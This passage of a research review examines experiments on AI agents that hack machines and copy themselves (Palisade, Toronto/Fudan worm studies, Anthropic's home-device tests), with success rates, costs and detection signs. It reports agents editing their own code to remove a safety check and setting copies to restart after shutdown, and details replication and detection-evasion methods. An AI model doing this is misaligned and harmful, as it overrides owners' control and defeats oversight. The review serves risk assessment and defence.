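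Palisade also ran one chain without containers or saved states. It rented four machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the first machine, it gave Qwen3.6-27B a single set of instructions. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the instructions and launched the copy, which did the same to the next machine. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. Palisade then stopped it while the last replica was still working.

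This run meets the stricter definition of a replica, because two successive copies went on to copy themselves. But it is a single run, and if each hop had the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the main test, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The agents never had to look for a target, because Palisade had set up each machine so that the same name led to the next one. Distance made no difference to the agent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, but anyone trying to shut down such a chain would have to deal with several countries. Palisade also built a simulator that projects growth from its measured rates, assuming that targets never run out.

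Most of the successful agents in the study copied the weights from the machine they were on. In a smaller share of runs, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often.

### How soft the targets were

The main objection from outside experts is that the targets were too easy. In a Guardian interview quoted by Futurism, O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable, but expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

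Palisade's own account of the study's limits supports him. Each application had one easily exploited weakness and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall for web traffic, limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders. Each also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real web applications rarely do, so a real attacker would normally need more steps to get from the application to the machine.

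Two other experts questioned how new the method was in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, saw it as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about an AI system spreading on its own. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the system "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself), but he considered the rapid improvement over 12 months new.

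Palisade replies that its main contribution is evidence about the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research already shows open-weight models improving at hacking. The test's milestones separate copying from the break-in. Among runs that had gained full control, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica 57% of the time, Qwen3.5-122B 30% and Opus 4.6 83%. These figures depend much less on how easy the break-in was than the overall success rates do.

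The copying rates still depend on the machine. Palisade's targets had suitable processors that nobody else was using. On a real server, other programs might be occupying the processors or the disk, and an agent that removed them could alert the owner. The copying rates are reasonable evidence of what these agents can do on a suitable, idle machine, but the break-in rates provide very little evidence about well-defended networks.

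An agent outside the laboratory would first have to find such a machine. Palisade thinks this search is probably the main bottleneck, but did not test it. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish said that most computers an attacker might get into lack a chip that can run a capable model. He estimated that there are millions of suitable chips among billions of computers, and thought that finding one would be somewhat difficult but not necessarily a lasting barrier.

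Palisade argues that Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B are small enough to run on high-end consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 5090, which would greatly increase the number of possible targets. However, it ran its tests on data-centre processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so it could hold Qwen3.6-27B only in compressed form, and compression might reduce the model's ability to break in or install another copy.

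## Spreading through mixed networks: the Toronto and Fudan experiments of 2026

Palisade told each agent which machine to break into. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to explore a network of 33 machines, choose its own targets and keep spreading for a week. On average, it copied itself to about 20 of them. However, tools written by the researchers did much of the copying, and in these trials the model itself did not run on the captured machines.

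Most of the team's members work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The team calls the agent a worm. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching the weaknesses they rely on stops it. The Toronto agent examined each machine and worked out how to attack it, so patching one weakness would block only one of its ways in.

### The network and the agent

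The network imitated a company's, with 25 Linux machines, four Windows servers and four small connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart home gateway and an industrial sensor. Five of the Linux machines represented computers with a graphics processor large enough to run the model. The researchers planted at least one real type of weakness in every machine but did not tell the agent which weaknesses each machine had.

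The agent used a single open-weight model from 2025, which the paper does not name. The researchers compressed the model to fit on one 80-gigabyte processor and did not fine-tune it. They did 15 seven-day runs, each starting with one agent and continuing without human help.

This fairly small model relied heavily on the harness, which divided the work into eight phases and gave the agent only the tools and guidance for the current one. The harness checked that the agent had achieved each phase's goal before letting it move on, which guards against the false claims of success that AISI saw in RepliBench. It also made the agent drop approaches that kept failing, and it looked up public information about known weaknesses. Copies of the agent shared the passwords they found, and they reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine.

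Guan and colleagues argue that the harness limits what such agents can do more than the model does. They report that a simpler design failed quickly, but give no success rate for it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model because it had no second harness or second model on the same network for comparison.

### From 954 attempts to 306 copies

The 15 runs included 954 attempts on individual machines. The table shows these attempts at three stages, alongside the figures Clark gives for the same study in *Import AI 467*.

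| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage | Clark's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 954 | – | – |
| Found the weakness | 785 | 82% | About 80% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% | About 53% |
| Started a copy | 306 | 88% | 88% |
| All stages together | 306 of 954 | 32% | About 37% |

The overall figures come from multiplying the stages:

Counts of attempts: 0.823 × 0.441 × 0.884 = 0.321

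Clark: 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 = 0.373

The two results differ because they average over different things. The agents kept retrying machines they had failed to break into, so those machines account for a large share of the 954 attempts. For instance, all 15 attempts on one machine succeeded, while only one of 54 succeeded on another, so the second machine has more than three times the weight of the first in an average over attempts. Guan and colleagues also report averages that weight every machine equally, and Clark's first two figures are close to those.

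Both methods are valid. The 32% is the share of attempts that produced a copy, and the 37% is nearer to an agent's chance of success on a machine picked at random from this network. The 37% is probably slightly low, because machines whose weakness was easy to find also tended to be easy to take over. The paper's combined rates for finding the weakness and taking over the machine, averaged by machine, are 43% for published software flaws and 48% for more general weaknesses such as bad configuration. Multiplying these by 88% gives 38% and 42%.

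The paper describes the 44% as a success rate "over all attempts", but it applies only to attempts in which the agent had already found the weakness. The agent gained full control in 36% of all attempts.

The results for whole networks are higher because the agents could try again. In an average run, they took over 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied themselves to 20.4 (roughly 62%). Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* gives the second percentage. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, reports that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the network. The paper's own figure is 73.8%, but that is a share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the agents had identified in an average run.

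Retrying helped much less on the hardest machines. On four web servers, the agents succeeded in only 10 of 222 attempts. In 66% of the failures that occurred after an agent had found the weakness, the agent had chosen a suitable technique but made mistakes in the code or commands needed to carry it out. Newer open-weight models that write better code might therefore do considerably better with the same harness.

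Success also varied with the type of machine. By the paper's counts for individual machines, the agents gained full control in about 55% of attempts on the four connected devices, 33% on the Linux machines and 22% on the Windows servers. Guan and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty with Windows to training data, which mostly describes administering Windows through a graphical interface instead of text commands.

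Three of the Linux machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agents succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines, a better rate than on the network as a whole. The harness gave them public information about each weakness, including working instructions for two of the three. The results are good evidence that a small model can follow new instructions, but the agents did not discover the weaknesses themselves.

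The counts of machines that the agents took over and copied themselves to are fairly reliable, because the researchers also inspected the machines separately in case an agent had rewritten its own records. The 82% figure for finding weaknesses is less certain, since another language model judged whether the agent's description matched the real weakness. The paper is a preprint still under peer review. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment because the researchers have withheld the software to limit misuse.

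### What the copying tools removed

Copying was the most reliable of the three stages, the reverse of several other tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, for example, many of the agents broke in but then failed to install a copy.

The Toronto agent had the same trouble at first. It consistently made errors when setting up the software its copy needed, especially on machines with very little already installed. The researchers then built tools that packaged the agent's code, installed what it required and started the copy. The agent could call a tool instead of writing every command, but no tool worked on every machine, so it still had to solve problems such as missing permissions or incompatible software.

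Guan and colleagues measured the 88% success rate in agents that had the tools. They do not give a rate for agents without them, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Fudan's earlier agents also received ready-made scripts, but only for starting the model and harness.

The 88% is weak evidence of what the model can do alone, because people had already solved the hardest part by writing the tools. RepliBench's Recursive Replication tasks, by contrast, test whether an agent can do that work itself. But the tools are a fair addition when testing what a malicious person could build around an open-weight model, since that person has to write them only once and every copy carries them to the next machine.

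The tools were one reason for the high rate. Another was that copies in the main runs did not include the model's weights. Each copy consisted of the harness and a connection to a model running elsewhere, so the agents did not have to transfer weights or install a model, steps at which many of Palisade's agents failed.

### Where the model ran

In the main runs, all the computing came from a pool of 30 processors belonging to the researchers, who had too few to equip 15 networks at once. When an agent captured one of the five machines that stood in for computers with a graphics processor, it started extra copies but gained no computing power. The paper's summary, however, describes a worm that runs its model on compromised machines. The design allows for this because a copy on a machine with a suitable processor installs the model there, and copies on weaker machines send it their requests.

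This arrangement also weakens the claim that the worm has no single point of failure. Each copy passed its requests back through the copies before it to the machine where the run started, which sent them to the pool. Switching off that first machine would presumably have left every copy without a model. A worm with the model installed on several captured computers could redirect its requests, but the main runs did not test this ability.

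The researchers separately tested whether the agent could install the model on the five machines, this time with real graphics processors. They gave the agent full access to each machine, so it did not have to break in. It installed the model and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 82%. In 30 of the same 32 attempts, it completed the simpler job of starting a copy that used the shared pool.

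The gap between 30 and 22 roughly shows how much harder a model is to install than a harness, even with prepared tools. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their own software and expect a more mature harness to do better.

Combining the two experiments gives a rough success rate for the complete process. In the main runs, the agents gained full control in 56 of 108 attempts on these five machines, or 52%. If installation then succeeded 69% of the time, about 36% of attempts would have produced a copy with its own model, though no run measured this directly.

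U of T Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* quotes Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the work, as saying that the cost would drop to nearly zero once someone had launched a worm. This reasonably describes the design, but in the experiment that measured the spread, the researchers supplied the computing themselves, though they used little of it. The 15 runs shared 30 processors, an average of two each, or 336 processor-hours per run in a week. At $1 to $2 an hour, the rental price of an A100, a run would cost $336 to $672, or about $16 to $33 for each copy. The real price would probably be higher, since 20 of the 30 processors were a newer type.

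An attacker could therefore afford an outbreak the size of the test without stealing computing power. Stolen processors would matter more for a large outbreak, or for an attacker who did not want to depend on a hosting company that could close the account.

### Changes the agents made themselves

Some agents went beyond their instructions. Several times, an agent edited its own code to remove a safety check that had stopped a copy from starting. The check was meant to prevent accidental launches outside the laboratory, and the separate barriers around the network held throughout. In two runs, an agent set its copy to restart automatically if someone shut it down. These are isolated cases, but they are examples of the adaptation that Kinniment and colleagues included in their definition of ARA.

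The researchers excluded one run from the results because they had accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords with the agent's code. The agent found the passwords and shared them with its copies, which then spread rapidly. After about 80 hours, the researchers stopped every agent they could find but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

### Fudan's two studies

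Researchers at Fudan also moved on to studying break-ins and groups of machines in 2026. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems can break into computers on their own. The study is a collaboration with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. It treats breaking in as one component of a larger danger, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious harm.

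Secondhand figures for what appears to be this study are 19 models, 300 servers and success rates from 10.7% to 69.3%. Those rates match 32 and 208 successes out of 300, which would fit one result per server for each model. If so, the gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by chance.

The range combines open-weight and closed models, so the 69.3% may not be an open-weight result. Luo and colleagues measured break-ins rather than replication, so the closest Toronto figure is the 36% of attempts that gained full control, not the 32% that produced a copy. The comparison is still rough because the two studies used different servers and harnesses.

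The other Fudan experiment, for which this report also relies on secondhand figures, used a chain of three machines and two models, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. A result for one model would be weak evidence about the other. Only the agent using Qwen3-235B could copy its own weights, which take up about 470 gigabytes in 16-bit format and need at least six 80-gigabyte processors. Few machines outside data centres could hold such a copy, whereas the Toronto model needed only one processor.

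### What each test supplied

The Toronto and Palisade tests made different parts of the work easier.

| | Guan and colleagues, main runs | Guan and colleagues, installation test | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Agent chose | Supplied | Supplied |
| Full access to the machine | Agent had to gain it | Supplied | Agent had to gain it |
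| Special tools for copying | Supplied | Supplied | None for open-weight agents |
| Model on the new machine | Not installed | Installed | Installed |
| Active defences | None | None | None |
| Working copies once in control | 88% | 69% | 30% (Qwen3.5-122B), 57% (Qwen3.6-27B) |

The agents in the main Toronto runs had more freedom to choose than Palisade's, but almost any choice was a good one because every machine had a weakness and the network was flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks so that a break-in on one machine gives access to only a few others. Guan and colleagues call their layout a worst case and recommend dividing networks as a defence.

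The agents made about 64 attempts per run, 32% of which produced a copy. If only one attempt in ten had been on a machine with a usable weakness, and attempts on secure machines had taken just as long, a week's work would have produced about two copies instead of 20. Better target selection would raise the figure above two, but the Toronto experiment did not test whether the agents could recognise a secure machine and move on.

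The network also had no security software, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. U of T Engineering states that no single defence can stop the worm because it adapts, but the experiment did not test that claim against any defence. The worm's slowness would have been a disadvantage against real defenders. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, while an ordinary worm can spread as fast as the network allows.

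The number of captured machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, even though each new copy could attack others. One reason may be that more copies had to share a fixed pool of processors. A worm that captured processors as it spread might accelerate, but only if it found enough of them. Five of the 33 machines in the test network had them. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years and that most could hold their model, but this worldwide total gives little indication of how many an agent would find inside an ordinary company.

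## Anthropic's test on cheap home devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study by Zhou and Freeman on whether small open-weight models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A worm that could run on these devices would not need to find data-centre processors. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months away from this, but none of their experiments showed it happening, and their strongest result came from a very large model that was not copying itself.

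The study is about what Anthropic calls a weight-based replicator, a worm that carries a model's weights and runs the model on the devices it captures. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, Zhou and Freeman left out the break-in because earlier research had already shown that small models could exploit weaknesses in other machines. They focused on whether a model could set up inference on a device it had never encountered.

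The three main experiments are easy to confuse because each used a different model.

| | Television boxes | Hardware test | Network test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the installing | The researchers | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 |
| Model installed | Gemma4-26B-A4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Machines | 15 real Android boxes | Nine kinds of hardware | Eight emulated Android devices |
| Result | 0.39 tokens a second | Worked on eight of nine kinds | All eight devices in four of five runs, seven in the fifth |
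| Did an agent copy its own weights? | No | No | No |

### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports. The researchers used them to run Google's open-weight Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters. The model uses only about 4 billion of these to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), but the hardware has to hold all 26 billion. Even at 4 bits each, they take up about 13 gigabytes, far too much for one box.

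The researchers therefore divided the model's layers, which process text in sequence, among all 15 boxes. Each box handled two layers and passed its result to the next over a local network, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one every two and a half seconds. Very cheap hardware can therefore run a model of useful size, but people did all the installing, so this experiment provides no evidence that an agent could do it.

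At that speed, an agent would take days to do anything complicated. Installing a model on an unfamiliar device can require a great deal of written reasoning, many commands and repeated corrections. If the job took 100,000 tokens:

100,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 256,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

Anthropic made a similar estimate from the number of tokens its agents used in the installation experiments. At the speed of the television boxes, setting up inference on a new device would take Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. Gemma would produce roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time at 0.39 tokens a second, so the example above is near the low end.

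Sending the weights would take much less time. Over a 10-megabit connection, 13 gigabytes would transfer in about three hours.

Tom's Hardware points out that ordinary malware can start running on a suitable target within seconds, and that an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Once one copy of an AI worm had worked out how to set up a popular television box, it could save the commands as a program and reuse them on identical boxes instead of reasoning through each installation. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid of this kind, in which conventional code handles routine work and the model handles the unexpected. Anthropic's estimates in hours are therefore most relevant to the first device of each kind.

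### Nine kinds of hardware

In the hardware test, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B tried to install Meta's older and slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B on nine kinds of hardware. These included small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, a Google AI processor and a PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The agent got inference running on eight of the nine.

The test is good evidence that a model small enough for a home computer can sometimes respond to a failed installation on unfamiliar hardware by reading the error message and trying something else. It is weaker evidence about television boxes, because several of the nine machines were far more powerful than a television box.

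Eight out of nine is also a count of hardware types, not a success rate. In a separate experiment that gives a better idea of the agent's reliability, Qwen3.5-9B without help set up inference in only 45% of its attempts.

### Learning from failed attempts

That experiment used a harness called Memento. When an agent failed or got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the previous agent's error logs, notes and record of what it had tried. The researchers ran six generations. According to 华尔街见闻, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without further training of the model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the fifth generation reached 84%.

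Extra attempts alone would not explain the increase, since an agent that learned nothing from its predecessors should keep succeeding about 45% of the time. The practical gain is easiest to see with two attempts at the same device:

Without notes: 1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 70%

With notes: 1 − 0.55 × 0.39 ≈ 79%, up to 1 − 0.55 × 0.16 ≈ 91%

These figures assume that the later success rates apply to devices on which the first agent failed. Such devices may be harder than average.

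If the notes record only the solution for one type of device, they would be of little use to a real worm on another type. That might not matter much if the worm were spreading among millions of similar devices, because each copy could pass the same solution to the next.

Zhou and Freeman also let Qwen3.5-9B query Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger closed model, for advice, but this did not help. When the small model hit a complicated fault, it could not work out what to ask. Inherited notes avoid this problem because the harness gives them to the new agent automatically.

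### GLM-5.2 on eight emulated devices

Only the network test covered every step of spreading from one device to another. The researchers rented eight machines in Google's cloud, each emulating an Android 15 device, and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the other devices, connect to them, transfer its files, install Llama 3.1 8B, check that it worked and start a new agent there.

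The open-weight GLM-5.2 completed this on all eight devices in four of the five runs and on seven in the other, for a total of 39 out of 40. With only five runs, the true chance of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too large for the emulated devices. Its 744 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes in 16-bit format, which would fill 19 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The agents spread from device to device, but GLM-5.2 directed them from that server throughout and did not install itself on any of the devices. The copies of Llama 3.1 8B showed that the installations worked, but they did not direct the spread.

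As in the main Toronto runs, the agents did not take the model with them, so switching off GLM-5.2's server would presumably have stopped them all at once. Zhou and Freeman's main concern about a worm on home devices is that it would have no central point to shut off, and this test did not produce such a worm.

Even Llama 3.1 8B would be a tight fit on a real television box. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory the better boxes have.

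The researchers also made the emulated devices easy to get into. Each had a debugging connection, meant for software developers, that accepted commands without checking who sent them. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report, this is the weakest part of the demonstration. On standard Android devices, this connection stays off until the owner turns it on, and newer versions of Android also ask the owner to approve each computer that tries to connect.

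The assumption is more realistic for the cheapest boxes. Researchers at the security company Synthient studied Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that took over many of these boxes, and found that some came from the factory with the debugging connection already open. An agent that could only enter through an open connection would fail on most branded televisions, but it would still have targets among these boxes.

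### Why the smaller models failed the sequence

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full test, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. The smaller models completed many individual steps but not the whole sequence.

Failures accumulate, which is part of the explanation. An agent with a 45% success rate would install a model on three devices in a row only 9% of the time. At 84%, the best rate with inherited notes, that rises to 59%. These figures don't include the agent's other steps, which are finding each device, transferring the files and starting the next agent correctly.

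Mistakes in a sequence of steps are also harder to repair, because an agent may have to trace a fault back to an earlier step, possibly on another machine. Qwen3.5-9B had trouble with this kind of diagnosis even on a single device with an adviser available.

Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open-weight models finished the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2, and that they could not make good use of a larger model when they were able to ask it for help. This implies that at least one smaller model could finish when GLM-5.2 directed it. If so, the smaller models' main weakness was probably planning and diagnosis, since they could carry out the commands once a stronger model had decided what to do.

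Not every small model has this weakness in every setting. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, which also has fewer than 30 billion parameters, broke into three machines in succession and installed its own weights on each one. However, Palisade had specified the order of the steps, and the machines had data-centre processors instead of the limited hardware of a home device. Small models' trouble with the sequence in Anthropic's test is therefore a poor basis for concluding that no small model can replicate.

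### What two million boxes could compute

Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B if every 15 devices shared one. The total speed follows from the rate the researchers measured:

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 groups

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens a second

华尔街见闻 reports a total of 80,000 tokens a second, about 50% more than the measured rate of 0.39 tokens a second per group supports. Each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second to reach that total. A group might manage this by working on several texts at once, since each box otherwise sits idle while the other 14 work.

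Even 52,000 is probably too high for boxes in people's homes. The 15 test boxes shared a fast local network. Few homes have 15 boxes, so most groups would have to work over the internet, with a delay each time one box passed its result to the next.

Anthropic estimates that the fleet has the computing power of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which volny.centrum.cz describes as an upper limit. At Palisade's rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour. An attacker who only wanted computing power could rent it far more easily. As with the Toronto worm, stolen hardware would matter more to an attacker who did not want to depend on a hosting company.

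Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would require about 6,300 years of agent work in total. The elapsed time would be much shorter because the agents would work in parallel. Growing from one group of 15 boxes to 133,000 groups takes about 17 doublings. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and at three days per doubling, building the fleet would take about seven weeks.

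However, a three-day doubling time is optimistic for the boxes in the test. To double, each group has to capture another 15 boxes. If it reasoned through every installation at 71 hours each, doubling would take about 44 days, and 17 doublings would take two years. Reusing saved commands could make this much faster. Both calculations assume that the worm never runs out of vulnerable devices and that nobody removes it.

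Slow growth would give internet providers time to respond. *Anthropic предупреждает* cites an earlier botnet, Mirai, where isolating infected networks cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. Transfers of several gigabytes and constant traffic between boxes would also make an AI worm easier to notice than most malicious software.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models (around 30 billion parameters) keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability in the simplified tests by the end of 2026. They add that small weight-based replicators may be possible soon afterwards. The prediction relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many general tests of AI models.

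Some news reports made the prediction sound stronger. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. Matching GLM-5.2 would mean something more limited, because its test used devices with an open connection and the model ran elsewhere. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic stressed it had not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

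A small model that reached GLM-5.2's level would still need a device with enough memory to run it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes. That is too much for one television box but would fit in the 24 gigabytes of graphics memory on a gaming PC with an RTX 4090. Such a PC would also produce text far faster than a group of boxes, so home computers may be more attractive targets than the devices in the study's headlines.

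According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of replicating AI systems could take over the internet with a botnet that would be hard to remove, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Zhou and Freeman's experiments do not test anything on that scale. Zhou and Freeman are also less certain about what form replication would take. They mention a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a skilled hacking model that breaks into data centres, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits.

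Using a general index to predict replication is risky because the small models failed specifically at combining many steps without an uncorrected mistake. Scores on general tests can rise without much improvement in that ability. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a possible example from late November. Inkling 2 Mini, a new open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, beats the similarly sized Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. Yet it ranked lower in the first independent test of practical coding work, because it read the code but edited no files. An agent with the same habit could read an error message and never repair the installation.

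It is still unclear whether the forecast has come true. In late November 2026 the deadline was a month away, and coding scores for the newest small models are not enough to answer the question. The most direct check would be to have a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters repeat GLM-5.2's network test. To show that a small weight-based replicator is possible, the model would also have to install its own weights on each device and run from them.

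## Staying online and avoiding detection

Once a copy is running from its own weights, a fault, an unpaid bill or an observant administrator could still shut it down, and the longer it stays online, the more likely it is that one of them will. Existing tests cover little of this because most stopped soon after the copy first answered a request, and none of the main ones included defenders trying to find and remove it.

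### What persistence tests require

In RepliBench, AISI's set of component tasks, persistence means keeping access to new machines and staying out of human control for long periods. AISI's announcement gives a narrower example, the Command & Control task family, in which an agent has to follow a fixed specification to build software that directs a network of machines. The agent could do that without keeping anything online for long, so a pass is better evidence of programming skill than of the ability to persist.

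AISI's latest top score for persistence, from the third quarter of 2025, is 70%, and only replication onto new machines scored lower. The score is an average over attempts at the tasks, not the share of copies that stayed online. AISI's chart of open-weight models combines all four domains, so it gives no separate persistence score for them.

*SOCK* gives results for the open-weight model GLM-4.5. The benchmark ranks persistence on six levels. At level 0, a program stops when the process that started it stops. At level 1, it carries on in the background, and at level 2, a scheduler restarts it at set times. The top three levels involve embedding the program ever deeper in the machine, down to the hardware. GLM-4.5 passed the tasks at levels 1 and 2, but *SOCK* has no tasks above level 2. To pass the level 2 task, the agent only had to schedule a harmless script, not restart itself.

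*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also included open-weight models in its shutdown test. The test measured whether the models kept a service available, but only inside a cluster they already managed.

An open-weight agent with a human backer could probably restart after a fault. Ordinary software does this routinely, and the backer could prepare a restart script once and include it in every copy, much as the Toronto researchers did with their copying tools. METR's agents failed to write such a script in 2023, but an agent with a backer may never need to. A script would help much less if a bill went unpaid or an administrator wiped the disk.

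### How long the copies ran

The table shows when the main tests ended and what kinds of failure they could have revealed.

| Test | When it ended | Failures it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | When the copy answered a greeting | A faulty installation |
| *SOCK* | When the agent finished each small task | A program that stops with its parent process |
| Palisade, main runs | When the replica answered requests | A faulty installation |
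| Palisade, four rented machines | After 2 hours 41 minutes | Faults in the first hours |
| Toronto | After seven days | Faults within a week, with no defenders |

In Palisade's longest chain, the first replica had probably been running for about two hours when the researchers stopped the experiment. Two hours is too short to distinguish a durable copy from a fragile one. Suppose that a copy has a 20% chance of being lost on any given day:

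Chance of surviving two hours: 0.8^(2/24) ≈ 98%

Chance of surviving 30 days: 0.8^30 ≈ 0.1%

Such a copy would almost always pass a two-hour test and almost never last a month.

A longer test would be expensive, which may be one reason testers stop early. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of copies survive a month, researchers would have to run 29 copies for a month without losing any. If each copy needed one A100 processor, that would cost about $21,000 to $42,000 at the rental prices Palisade gives.

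The Toronto experiment ran for a week, longer than the other tests. Guan and colleagues recorded chains of copies up to seven generations long, with an average of about five. But their main results count the machines that the agents reached, not how long each copy survived. The copies also used a model on the researchers' own processors, so they didn't have to keep one running themselves.

In a passage Clark quotes, the researchers attribute the worm's resilience to retries by different copies. Retrying helps a worm spread, which is different from surviving an attempt to remove it.

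### What a self-hosted copy reveals

A copy with its own model avoids monitoring by a model provider but leaves more traces on the machine and the network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists four signs that defenders could look for:

- **Large transfers.** Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Even if the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B's weights had taken the full hour to transfer, the traffic would have averaged about 264 megabits a second.
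- **Processor use.** The transfer happens once, but the copy uses the processors whenever it is working. An owner who normally leaves them idle at night might notice.
- **New services.** The copy needs software that loads the model and waits for requests. On a machine that has never run a language model, that software would be out of place.
- **Scanning.** An agent looking for its next target contacts many machines, and its failed attacks can also leave records. The Toronto agents made about 43 unsuccessful attempts in an average week.

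These signs should be fairly easy to find in the tests so far, because the agents made little effort to hide them. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no instructions or tools for hiding its activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers the Toronto study stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

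### The dispute over traffic

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who called Palisade's targets too soft, also thinks the models' size would give them away. In a Guardian interview quoted by Futurism, he said an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it broke into another machine. For a skilled attacker, he said, this would be like walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain".

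In its paper, Palisade answers part of this objection. It accepts that defenders could detect a copy in principle, but argues that large model transfers and model-serving software are routine on networks used for AI work. Its agents also moved the weights in several ways and set up each replica differently, so a detection rule based on one copy might miss the next. Palisade notes that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

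The median has since risen to 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). In 52% of investigations, the organisation found the first evidence itself, compared with 43% the year before. In the rest, it presumably learned of the intrusion from someone else, such as another company or the attacker.

The newer figure appears to strengthen Palisade's argument, but neither median is a good estimate of how long a self-hosted copy would go unnoticed. Both come from intrusions by people, many of whom were trying to stay hidden and had no need to move a language model onto each machine. In 2025, the median was 122 days for espionage cases and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Kutscher explains that espionage groups often operate from routers and similar network devices, which usually lack monitoring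 software. One type of malicious program stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. These devices have too little storage to hold a capable model's weights, though some might hold a small copy that relies on a model elsewhere.

Spreading also gives defenders more chances to notice. If each transfer independently had a 10% chance of prompting an investigation, the chance that ten transfers would prompt none is about 35%. At 50% per transfer, it would be about 0.1%. However, an investigation that begins days later may come too late to stop the next copies.

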